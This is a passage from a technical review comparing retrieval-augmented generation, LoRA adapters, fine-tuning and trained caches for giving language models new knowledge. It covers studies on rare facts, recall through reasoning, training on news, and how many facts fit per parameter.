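In practice, a system doesn't know in advance which document holds the answer. Rakotonirina and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which a search retrieved up to ten chunks and the system loaded the adapters or caches for the documents they came from. With LoRA, it averaged the adapters. For three documents, this gives

`W = W₀ + (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃) / 3`

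The useful adapter now has a third of its original strength, and the model also receives two sets of changes from documents that don't answer the question.

LoRA's accuracy fell sharply when it used three retrieved chunks instead of one. On TechQA, it dropped from 57.4 to 23.5, barely above the 21.1 that Qwen scored with no document. On FinQA, it dropped from 34.5 to 4.9. Three other ways of merging the adapters scored within about a point of simple averaging, so the merging formula was probably not the main problem. Rakotonirina and colleagues acknowledge that other methods of selecting or combining adapters might do better.

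Training a single adapter on all the documents avoids merging and is closer to what most developers mean by fine-tuning. This method scored 40.0 on TechQA and 13.0 on FinQA, better than merging three adapters but far below the 74.3 and 49.0 that LoRA scored when each document had its own adapter and the right one was always loaded. Much of the good result for training in the first test therefore depended on knowing which document to use.

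Ordinary RAG and Cartridges both maintained their accuracy as the number of retrieved chunks grew. On TechQA, Cartridges scored 70.7 with one chunk and 70.9 with ten, while Compaction fell from 65.4 to 26.4. On LongHealth, Cartridges rose from 70.8 to 83.2 because retrieving more chunks made it more likely that the right patient was included.

Cartridges remained accurate when several were loaded together only if they had been trained for it. Hardalov and colleagues first trained a Cartridge for each of the 20 LongHealth patients separately. Accuracy was 73.6 percent with only the relevant patient's Cartridge loaded, but fell to 26.0 percent with all 20 loaded, which was worse than with no records at all. They then changed the training so that, in a quarter of the examples, other patients' Cartridges were also loaded and the model had to answer from the right one. Accuracy rose to 79.0 percent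 with one Cartridge and 77.8 percent with all 20.

Search still matters after this training. When Hardalov and colleagues loaded a random selection that left out the right patient, accuracy was only 27 to 31 percent. Rakotonirina and colleagues had an easier search problem, since at least one of the top ten chunks came from the needed document for about 95 percent of questions or more. In a collection where search fails more often, both RAG and Cartridges would lose some of their lead.

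### Cost per question

Once training is over, LoRA needs the least computation of these methods because the model processes only the question. When a prompt includes a document, the model must process that too, which adds about 1,000 tokens for a FinQA document and nearly 12,000 for a LongHealth record. Systems can avoid some of this work by caching prompts they reuse.

Stored caches fall in between. Rakotonirina and colleagues loaded ten Cartridges, each a twentieth of the original length, in 30 to 50 milliseconds. Processing the ten full documents, about 120,000 tokens, would take 400 to 800 milliseconds. But ordinary RAG retrieves chunks, and ten chunks from LongHealth contain fewer than 10,000 tokens, so Cartridges would save less time compared with a typical RAG system. Hardalov and colleagues compared Cartridges with ordinary RAG and found that they matched or exceeded its accuracy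 with a third to a quarter of the prompt tokens.

Against these savings, the developer has to pay for generating the questions and for the training, and do it again when a document changes.

### Written answers in farming, car manufacturing and medicine

Several groups have compared the methods on specialist documents. In *RAG vs Fine-tuning*, Balaguer, Benara and colleagues (2024) used 573 documents about farming in Washington State. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on questions about the documents and tested it on 273 other questions that people had curated. GPT-4 scored each written answer against a list of points that a good answer should contain, and separately judged whether the answer was fully correct.

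| System | Score against the list | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75% | 36% |
| GPT-4 with RAG | 80% | 60% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4 | 81% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4 with RAG | 86% | 61% |

Training and retrieval were level on the first measure, but retrieval led by 15 points on the second. The two measures can give different results when an answer is only partly correct. For example, one question was about the main concern with dust blowing from overworked fields, and the reference answer was "Soil loss and air quality". A fine-tuned Llama 2 model mentioned only soil erosion, which covers half of the reference answer but isn't fully correct.

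RAG had this lead even though its search sometimes missed the source passage. With three chunks per question, it found the passage 81.5 percent of the time, and 75.0 percent after Balaguer and colleagues expanded the collection to 3,888 documents. Training was also at a disadvantage, because a smaller model with RAG had written the training answers, and any mistakes it made went into the training data.

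*Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026), a study at BMW, compared RAG with fine-tuning on car manuals and internal reports of vehicle faults. It tested two GPT-4o models and two Llama models, and GPT-4o judged the written answers. RAG consistently beat fine-tuning, but the test slightly favored RAG because it could search every manual section and fault report, while the fine-tuned models saw only the facts in their training questions. Sturm and colleagues generated as many questions as they could from each text to reduce this advantage.

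They also estimated what a correct answer costs when a person has to check each reply:

`cost = (G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S))`

Sturm and colleagues estimated the cost of a correct answer from the cost of running the system once, the cost of checking the reply, which they set at 10 cents, and the cost of having a person find the answer instead, which they set at $1. They also included the chance that the reply is correct and the chance that the user tries again after a wrong one. RAG cost more to run than the original model because its prompts were longer, but its total cost was the lowest because people had to step in less often. On the fault reports, one model without RAG or fine-tuning cost $1.43 per correct answer, more than leaving the work to a person.

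Results in cardiology were more mixed. *ECG-LLM* (Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff, 2025) used the same literature on electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to fine-tune two Llama 3.1 models and to supply a RAG system. On 534 multiple-choice questions that an expert had checked, the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model scored 88.2 percent and the same model with RAG scored 86.5 percent. With the 8-billion-parameter model, RAG scored slightly higher, at 85.0 percent compared with 84.3 percent for fine-tuning.

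A cardiologist then graded written answers to 50 new questions. The smaller model with RAG answered all ten simple factual questions correctly, and the larger one answered nine completely and one incompletely. None of the fine-tuned models' answers to these questions were completely wrong, but some were incomplete or partly wrong. The other 40 questions asked for lists or for relationships between findings, unlike most of the training questions. On these, the fine-tuned models gave more completely wrong answers than the original models, while both RAG systems ranked level with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the best model in the test.

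This is a small sample with a single grader, but automatic grading also had problems. Word-overlap measures ranked the fine-tuned models first and the RAG systems last, probably because fine-tuning had taught the models to phrase their answers like the reference answers. In a sample of a judge model's grades for the fine-tuned models, an expert found that nearly half of the answers marked wrong were right.

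*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested two models with 4 billion parameters on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The general model, Gemma 3, scored 46.4 percent, and MedGemma, a version that Google had trained further on medical data, scored 53.3 percent. Adding RAG made no statistically significant difference to either score. These results support choosing a medical model for that exam, but they don't show that training is the better way to add a given set of documents, because the retrieved passages were explanations from another exam, not the material that MedGemma had learned from. Many of the questions also required a diagnosis that no single passage would state.

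## Which method does better on rare and recent facts?

Retrieval has its largest advantage on facts that appeared only a few times in a model's pretraining text or, like recent facts, not at all. However, one 2026 result suggests that large models store many rare facts that they fail to produce when asked. In another, a new way of training news into a model performed almost as well as a good search system.

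### How accuracy depends on frequency

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated how often a fact appears in pretraining data by counting the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that name both Dante and Florence. The count is rough, because when they read one such document for each of 300 questions, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

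Closed-book accuracy still closely tracked the number of relevant documents. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered 25 percent correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000.

People who could read the background text did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, which the first model had mostly got wrong. This is good evidence that training on relevant documents raises accuracy.

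Larger models did better on rare facts, but the improvement was slow. Accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people, although their introduction mentions 10^15. Neither figure is much use as a forecast, because the largest model they tested had fewer than 2 × 10^11 parameters.

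Researchers often can't count the training documents that mention a subject, because many developers keep their training data secret. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article instead. They built PopQA, a dataset that many later studies use, by drawing about 14,000 triplets from Wikidata, covering 16 relations, and turning them into questions with a template for each relation.

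One version of GPT-3 answered 35 percent of PopQA correctly, but only 19 percent of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. A much smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, scored 15 percent on those 4,000, so size helped mainly with popular subjects. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, because accuracy was high even for obscure subjects when the question asked for a country, which a model can often infer from a name.

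Kandpal and colleagues saw a clearer benefit from model size on rare facts, possibly because they used Natural Questions. Most subjects in that dataset are popular, so their rare facts may often be about well-known people and places.

### Fine-tuning and retrieval on PopQA

Soudani and colleagues compared the two methods on three question sets, using twelve models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters. They had a language model write question and answer pairs from the opening summary of each subject's Wikipedia page, and fine-tuned each model on these pairs with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights less precisely. For oracle retrieval, they put the same summary in the prompt. Both methods therefore had the same information, though some summaries did not contain the answer.

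The table gives the percentage of correct answers on PopQA for five of the models.

| Model | Parameters | Original | Fine-tuned | Oracle retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-small | 80 million | 2.7 | 7.3 | 47.5 | 61.4 |
| StableLM2 | 1.6 billion | 17.0 | 21.8 | 76.1 | 82.1 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 21.5 | 30.7 | 80.3 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 32.5 | 32.8 | 81.3 | 81.5 |
| FlanT5-xxl | 11.3 billion | 11.3 | 15.9 | 75.2 | 75.0 |

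Fine-tuning added 9 points to Mistral's score and retrieval added 59. Llama 3, which did best without help, gained almost nothing from fine-tuning.

Across the three question sets, fine-tuning a model before giving it documents raised accuracy in 20 of 21 comparisons for models with up to 3 billion parameters. For models with 7 billion or more, it lowered accuracy in 10 of 15, mostly by a point or two. Soudani and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning weakened the larger models' ability to reason from the prompt.

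Full fine-tuning did far more damage of this kind. It raised StableLM2's closed-book score to 25.7, higher than QLoRA did, but with the summary in its prompt the model scored only 32.5, down from 76.1 before training. The quality of the training questions mattered too. A second question writer produced over twelve times as many question-answer pairs, but StableLM2 scored 16.4 after QLoRA training on them, slightly worse than with no training.

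RAG scores higher with oracle retrieval than it would in practice, because a real search often misses the right passage. The best retriever that Soudani and colleagues tried ranked the right summary first for 59 percent of PopQA questions. With that retriever, Mistral answered 60.1 percent correctly, still about twice its score after fine-tuning. Its accuracy rose to 65.2 percent with three passages instead of one, and to 66.0 percent when the most relevant of the three was also repeated at the top of the prompt.

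### The effect of popularity on search

Soudani and colleagues also divided the questions into five groups by their subjects' page views. Retrieval helped most in the least popular group, where the models could answer few questions from memory. Fine-tuning helped in every group. For Mistral and Llama 3, it also helped most in the least popular group, but it remained far behind retrieval there.

Real retrievers found the right page more often for obscure subjects than for famous ones, because few other pages mention an obscure subject and could be mistaken for the right one. As a result, accuracy with real retrievers was high in the least popular group and fell across the next three. It rose again in the most popular group, even though retrieval was worst there, probably because the models answered from memory when the passages were unhelpful.

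Kandpal and colleagues found a mild trend in the other direction, with BM25 doing better on facts with more relevant documents. The two studies measured different things. Soudani and colleagues counted a search as successful only if it returned the opening of the subject's own page. For a famous subject, another page may also state the answer, but they counted a search that returned only that page as a miss.

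A bad passage can also spoil an answer the model would have got right. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 one retrieved passage for each PopQA question and compared the results with its closed-book answers. Retrieval corrected 17 percent of the answers and spoiled 10 percent, for a net gain of 7 percentage points. The passage contained the right answer for 88 percent of the corrected questions but only 14 percent of the spoiled ones.

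They therefore tried searching only when the subject's page views fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each relation. This raised GPT-3's top score to 46.5 percent, 5.3 points above the best method that treated every question alike. It helped smaller models much less, because they had memorized so little that searching was nearly always the better choice.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Long-tail Knowledge in Retrieval Augmented Large Language Models*, used a more elaborate score to decide which questions concern rare knowledge. Using retrieval only for those questions made their systems more than four times as fast on average and slightly improved answer quality. But calculating the score involves comparing the model's answer with the reference answer, which a system in real use would not have.

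### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

In the best version of Mallen and colleagues' system, GPT-3 answered questions about more popular subjects by first writing a passage about the subject from memory and then answering from that passage. This often worked better than answering directly, even though it gave the model no new information, so some of the model's closed-book errors must have come from failing to recall facts already in its weights.

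Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to measure how common such failures are. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia:

1. Give the model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears, and ask it to continue the text or answer a question about what comes next. If more than half of its graded answers to either prompt are correct, count the fact as stored.
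2. Ask four questions about the fact without the passage. Two ask for the object and two for the subject. Count the fact as recalled only if the model usually gets all four right.
3. Repeat the four questions with reasoning switched on, so that the model writes out intermediate text before it answers.

By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning, and still failed on 11 to 12 percent with it. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

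| Gemini 3 Pro | Most visited | Least visited |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Rare facts were nearly as likely as popular ones to be stored in the weights, but much harder to recall. The older studies could not have detected this, since a wrong closed-book answer doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or has stored it but can't recall it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor recalled fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion, so the small models in the older studies may actually have lacked most rare facts.

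The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions. A passage of about 100 words is a generous hint, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that could be guessed from it. Answering all four questions correctly is a strict test of recall. Wikipedia is also a favourable source, because developers are likely to include it in training. The results don't cover a company's internal files, and a fact on even a little-visited Wikipedia page is probably easier for a model to learn than one that appears once on an obscure website. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, concludes that failures on rare and time-sensitive knowledge have persisted as models have grown.

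Reasoning helped mainly with facts that were already stored. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, compared with 5 to 20 percent of those not stored. Reasoning therefore can't replace training or retrieval when a fact is missing from the weights.

### How reasoning recovers facts

A question such as where someone was born has no steps to work through, so it is not obvious why reasoning should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) changed the text that Gemini 2.5 Flash produces before it answers and found two causes of the improvement.

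Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the reasoning's length, accuracy was still higher than without reasoning. It rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions, a question set built from Wikidata triplets. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of this filler grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then shrank.

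The model also recalls related facts that make the answer easier to reach. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini gave a wrong name with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then turned reasoning off and put the list in the prompt without the tenth king. Gemini still answered correctly, but when given meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both question sets, lists of recalled facts helped considerably more than meaningless text of similar length.

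These lists work somewhat like retrieved passages, except that the model writes them itself and may get them wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4 percent of final answers were correct when all the checked facts were true, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent. Hard questions produce more errors in the reasoning and in the answer, which explains some of this difference. When Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question, attempts with false facts were still wrong more often, but the difference looked smaller.

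In a simulation, keeping only the attempts whose recalled facts were all true raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9 to 31.3 percent. But a system that has to search the web to check its reasoning loses much of the convenience of answering from memory, so training may be a better way to get this benefit. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that, by default, reasoning models recall facts less well than they could, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can improve their recall.

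### Open-ended questions about little-known subjects

In all of these tests, researchers chose which facts to ask about. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) instead asked models to list every fact they could about a subject, as triplets. Their main test uses 10,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects, half of which have articles of 311 words or fewer. The prompt includes an instruction to return an empty list for unfamiliar subjects.

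Precision is the share of a model's triplets that the reference documents support, which were the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. Recall is the share of the reference facts that the model listed. An unsupported triplet may still be true, because 20 pages contained only about 41 percent of the information in 200 pages. The precision scores therefore can't be read directly as hallucination rates.

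Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models in September and October 2026. Commercial models gave the best results, but several open-weight models came close. More reasoning helped only some models. Requiring a standard format for the triplets made the lists substantially more accurate but less complete. Prompting models to trade precision for recall had little effect, which suggests that users can't easily control how cautious a model is about little-known subjects.

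### Training on recent news

A model can't work out by reasoning what happened after its cutoff date, so the developer has to supply that information. In Ovadia and colleagues' test of 2023 events, retrieval did much better than continued pretraining. *RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger form of training on a much larger collection of news.

They gathered about 170,000 Chinese news articles from June and July 2025 and translated them into English. The models, Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, predate the articles. GPT-5 wrote 10,000 test questions. RING works as follows:

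1. Copy part of each layer. Earlier research suggests that a layer's MLP, the block that follows attention, holds much of a model's factual knowledge. RING keeps the original MLP unchanged and adds a copy to store the news. A small router chooses between them for each token.
2. Continue pretraining on the articles, changing only the copy. The training text includes 1.6 million fragments of three sentences, each with its article's title.
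3. Fine-tune the model on 317,000 examples in which it writes out a relevant fragment from memory and then answers the question.
4. Use reinforcement learning to improve this recall. The model earns rewards for using the right format, for reproducing the correct fragment closely and for giving the right answer.

At test time, the model writes a passage itself instead of looking one up, as a RAG system would. The table gives accuracy on the English questions and the delay before the 8-billion-parameter model produces its first token.

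| Method | 8 billion | 14 billion | Delay (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.75% | 7.26% | 0.30 s |
| LoRA | 21.37% | 22.70% | 0.34 s |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.92% | 28.78% | 0.39 s |
| RING | 35.08% | 41.19% | 0.40 s |
| RAG, one document | 33.83% | 31.80% | 1.81 s |
| RAG, five documents | 37.18% | 35.21% | 4.05 s |
| RAG, best three of ten after reranking | 39.51% | 38.26% | 4.05 s |

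With the smaller model, RING beat RAG with one document but not the stronger RAG systems. With the larger model, it beat every RAG system in English. On the Chinese questions, RAG with reranking beat RING by 8.7 points with the smaller model and 1.9 with the larger. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than even the simplest RAG system in this table.

RING's advantage over other training methods comes largely from better recall. Without reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.41 percent, only slightly more than with full fine-tuning. Even on the articles the model had memorized best, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 20 percent to more than 32 percent. The separate copy of the MLP also helped, since an ordinary model without it scored 30.59 percent.

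No method answered even half of the questions correctly, and the grader did not separate false answers from refusals.

News also keeps arriving, so a model needs repeated updates. When Xu and colleagues added 100,000 documents in stages and trained only on the new ones, accuracy with full fine-tuning fell from about 27 to 12 percent, while accuracy with RING stayed above 30 percent. RING still needs more training for every update. It also writes its passages from memory and may distort them, so a reader has to find the original article to check an answer.

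## How much training and how many parameters does storing a fact take?

By recent estimates, a fact takes up only a few parameters, but a model may have to train on it hundreds of times before it stores facts that efficiently. A model that is trained less, or on more facts than it can store, gives false answers even about facts in its training data.

### Training on a knowledge graph from scratch

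Hron and colleagues trained their models only on triplets from Google's Knowledge Graph, so they knew exactly how often each fact appeared in each model's training. Their main samples had about 6.5 million and 65 million triplets, roughly 1 and 10 percent of the graph. The models had from 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters, not counting the embedding table, which holds a vector for each token in the vocabulary.

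Each triplet appeared once per pass through the data. To test the models on unseen facts, the researchers held back all facts about certain subjects. Otherwise, a model might have worked out a held-back fact from a related one, such as a person's age from their date of birth.

A model of a given size needed 20 or more passes over the training facts to get close to its lowest error rate on them. Developers usually make only one or a few passes over ordinary text, but that text repeats many facts in different words.

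Adding facts raised the error rate when the model size and the number of passes stayed the same. With ordinary text, by contrast, more data usually improves a model's predictions. Knowing who designed one bridge hardly helps a model predict who designed another, so the model had to memorize most new facts separately.

The lowest error rates on seen facts came from the largest model on the 1 percent sample, at about 5 percent normally and 1.5 percent at temperature zero. On unseen facts, every model was wrong at least half the time, and too many passes made this worse.

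Hron and colleagues measured recall by drawing 16 answers from the model for each subject and relation. At temperature zero all 16 are the same, so if an article has five authors, the model names at most one, even if it has learned them all. At higher temperatures, models gave more of the correct answers, but also more false ones.

The best models were about ten times larger than the usual recommendation for that amount of training data. Hron and colleagues suggest that retrieval may reduce errors with less compute. They also trained detectors to pick out false objects, but the fewer errors a model made, the harder they were to detect.

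### Counting facts in bits

Judging whether a model has run out of room for facts requires measuring how much it can hold, in bits. Picking one of K equally likely answers takes log₂ K bits. For example, if Mira Solt is equally likely to have been born in any of 200 cities, her birthplace takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li used this measure in a 2024 paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series. They invented up to 20 million people and trained models from scratch on their biographies. From the loss on the names and facts, they estimated how many bits each model had stored. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size, and none stored more than 2.3. An exposure is one statement of the fact in any wording, so a single pass over a large text collection can include many exposures.

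Suppose a developer wants a model to store one million of these people. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Count the bits in each person's attributes. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns. The base-2 logarithm of their product is 47.6. The city where the person works adds nothing, because it follows from the employer.
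2. Add the names. There are 160 million possible names, so recording which million are in use takes about log₂ 160, or 7.3 bits per person.
3. Multiply the total of 54.9 bits by one million people, which gives 54.9 million bits.
4. Divide by the number of bits per parameter. At 2.3, the highest rate observed, the model needs at least 24 million parameters. For nearly perfect recall, Allen-Zhu and Li recommend allowing for 1.8, which gives about 30 million.

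With six attributes per person, that is about five parameters per fact. At the same rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, though this comparison relies on a rough estimate of what those texts contain.

The measure also helps explain the errors on the knowledge graph. On the 1 percent sample, the largest model had about 250 parameters per triplet, enough to store about 500 bits. Few triplets need that much, so lack of space probably wasn't the main cause of its remaining errors. On the 10 percent sample, it had only about 25 parameters per triplet, and training stopped after 20 passes.

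### How often a model must see a fact

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. A developer who could include each fact only 100 times would therefore need roughly twice as many parameters to store the same facts.

Irrelevant text in the training data greatly reduced how much useful knowledge models stored. When seven of every eight training tokens were "junk", models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge after 100 exposures than they did without the junk, and 1.3 times less after 1,000 exposures. Putting a marker before the useful text, similar to the name of the website it came from, reduced the gap at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

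This makes it difficult to add a few documents to a finished model. If a product manual states a fact once, ten passes over the manual provide only ten exposures. Generating many rewordings adds exposures and can also help the model use the fact in new forms.

Storing the weights less precisely can also reduce capacity. Rounding them from 16 bits to 8 after training made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced capacity to about 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

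### Do other estimates agree?

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much more pessimistic 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing all of Wikidata's facts would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes. At 2 bits per parameter, such a model could hold about 1,200 bits for each of the 1.7 billion Wikidata statements in FactNet, far more than most facts need.

Short training probably accounts for much of the difference. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, point out that Lu and colleagues used 50 to 200 passes over the training data for their estimate, although their own results kept improving up to 1,000 passes.

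Basareh and colleagues looked for the smallest one-layer model that could memorize every fact in a set of random triplets. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures and searched widely for the best training settings. As the sets grew from 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width, which is the length of the vector that represents each token, grew only logarithmically:

`width ≈ 2.756 ln(number of facts + 80.6) − 10.09`

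When all parameters are counted, including those in the embedding table, models that memorized 1,560 facts or more stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to the earlier estimate of 2. The largest set took about 6.4 parameters per fact. Every entity in these data had its own token, and therefore its own vector in the embedding table. For the largest set, the table held 99 percent of the model's parameters, so leaving it out makes the model appear to store far more than 2 bits per parameter.

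Morris and colleagues found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, when they trained models on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences allow an exact count because a model can't predict them from general knowledge of language. But memorizing them is a different task from learning a fact and answering a question about it.

### How much a LoRA adapter can hold

Most developers train new facts into a finished model, often with LoRA. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much adapters could store using sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, so a sequence contained 704 bits. If a trained model could encode a sequence in 200 bits, for example, it had stored the other 504.

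On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Storage per parameter rose with rank, from 2.39 bits at rank 1 to 3.40 at rank 16. Adapters on the MLP blocks stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters of similar size on the attention layers.

These figures come from very long training runs of up to 256,000 steps. After 16,000 steps, the same adapters and the fully fine-tuned model had stored 14 to 34 percent less than they eventually did.

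Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, tested real facts. They generated 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a public knowledge graph, and found 14,373 that Llama 3.1 8B never answered correctly. They trained rank-1 adapters on 1 to 3,000 of these unknown facts, with ten passes each. The table gives the percentage of new facts learned and scores on two multiple-choice tests. One of them, TruthfulQA, consists of questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

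| New facts | Learned | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 67.7 | 38.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 68.2 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 61.5 | 30.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 66.0 | 30.6 |
| 100 | 98 | 66.3 | 30.4 |
| 500 | 100 | 64.9 | 29.0 |
| 3,000 | 98 | 57.9 | 29.4 |

Even the smallest kind of adapter could learn nearly all of 3,000 facts, at least when tested on the same questions used in training. Mixing in ten known facts for every new one reduced the share learned to 48 percent, apparently because it slowed training. Training with ten rewordings of each question instead raised the share to 99 percent, slightly higher than training on the new facts alone, but the MMLU score fell to 44.1.

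Training on ten facts lowered the MMLU score more than training on 500, so the side effects did not grow steadily with the number of facts. The model trained on ten facts also gave distorted answers. It answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times, whereas the original model's most common correct answer came up 661 times.

Training also nearly eliminated abstention. The original model declined to answer 3,189 questions, about 15 percent of the total. After training on a single fact it declined 758, and after ten facts it declined none. Some of the extra answers were correct, but the model no longer declined questions it couldn't answer correctly. It also got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training.

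### When there are too many facts

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, calculate the lowest error rate possible when a model has too little memory for its facts. They imagine N possible questions, each with K equally likely answers and no pattern connecting them. The model sees the answers to M questions and has B bits in which to store them. The share of all N questions that it gets wrong is then at least

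`E ≥ (M/N) · δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)`

The last part of the formula covers facts the model never saw, where it has to guess. The part with δ* covers facts it did see. B/M is the number of bits available per fact, and δ* is the lowest error rate that any method of storage could achieve with that many bits. To find it, one solves this equation for the error rate D, where r is the number of bits per fact:

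`r = log₂ K + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) − D log₂(K − 1)`

When each fact has ten possible answers, perfect recall takes 3.32 bits per fact, so 160 bits can hold 48 facts. If the model stores 100 facts in the same space, it will get at least 27.5 percent of them wrong. With 500 facts, the minimum is 65.3 percent, compared with 90 percent for random guessing.

Training on more facts can still reduce overall error, because the model has to guess blindly on fewer questions. In an example with 5,000 possible questions and 160 bits of capacity, the minimum error over all questions falls from 89.1 percent with 50 facts to 85.5 percent with 2,000, even though the model recalls each fact it has seen less accurately. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found that accuracy falls below the theoretical limit once the training facts exceed a model's capacity, and they propose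 training on fewer facts.

Wang and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on invented names, each paired with a random digit. The table shows the percentage of questions about the training facts that Qwen3-8B answered incorrectly.

| Facts | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 2,048 | 11.8 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 8,192 | 70.4 | 38.2 | 10.5 |
| 28,672 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 71.2 |

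At each rank, the error rate was low for small numbers of facts and then rose steeply as the number grew. At higher ranks, the rise came later. It came between 2,048 and 8,192 facts at rank 4, and between 8,192 and 28,672 at rank 64. Using a larger base model helped less than raising the rank. With 8,192 facts at rank 16, Qwen3-32B was still wrong 29.1 percent of the time.

The pattern fits the theory, but the adapters probably hadn't reached their storage capacity. All 28,672 digits amount to about 95,000 bits. Tan and colleagues stored about 215,000 bits of random text in a rank-3 adapter on the attention layers of a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. The adapters in the table also had to learn to tell the names apart, which takes more capacity, but they had more parameters and were attached to a much larger model.

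Short training is probably part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues wrote each fact in two ways and made ten passes, so the model saw it only 20 times. But this can't be the whole explanation, because every row of the table had the same number of exposures. Facts seem to interfere with one another well before an adapter is full. Wang and colleagues treat rank as only a rough proxy for memory, and their experiments show how much a particular training run stored, which may be far less than the adapter could hold.

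The training setup can matter more than an adapter's rank. Pletenev and colleagues trained rank-1 adapters that learned 98 percent of 3,000 facts, while the rank-4 adapter in the table got 11.8 percent of 2,048 facts wrong. They placed their adapters on the MLP blocks and used a learning rate five times that of the rank-4 adapter.

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, found a similar limit with invented phone numbers. Accuracy fell as they added numbers, and it fell earlier at lower ranks. In their tests, low ranks held the most text per parameter, whereas Tan and colleagues found that storage per parameter rose with rank. The two groups measured storage differently, since Back and colleagues counted how much text an adapter could take before accuracy dropped below a threshold.

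Facts that follow from other facts take less space. When Wang and colleagues made 8,192 answers depend on 820 independent facts, the error rate was 9.1 percent, compared with 44.7 percent when every answer was independent. Some real facts also follow from others, so tests with random answers probably make real facts look harder to store than they are.

### Recognizing a fact before recalling it

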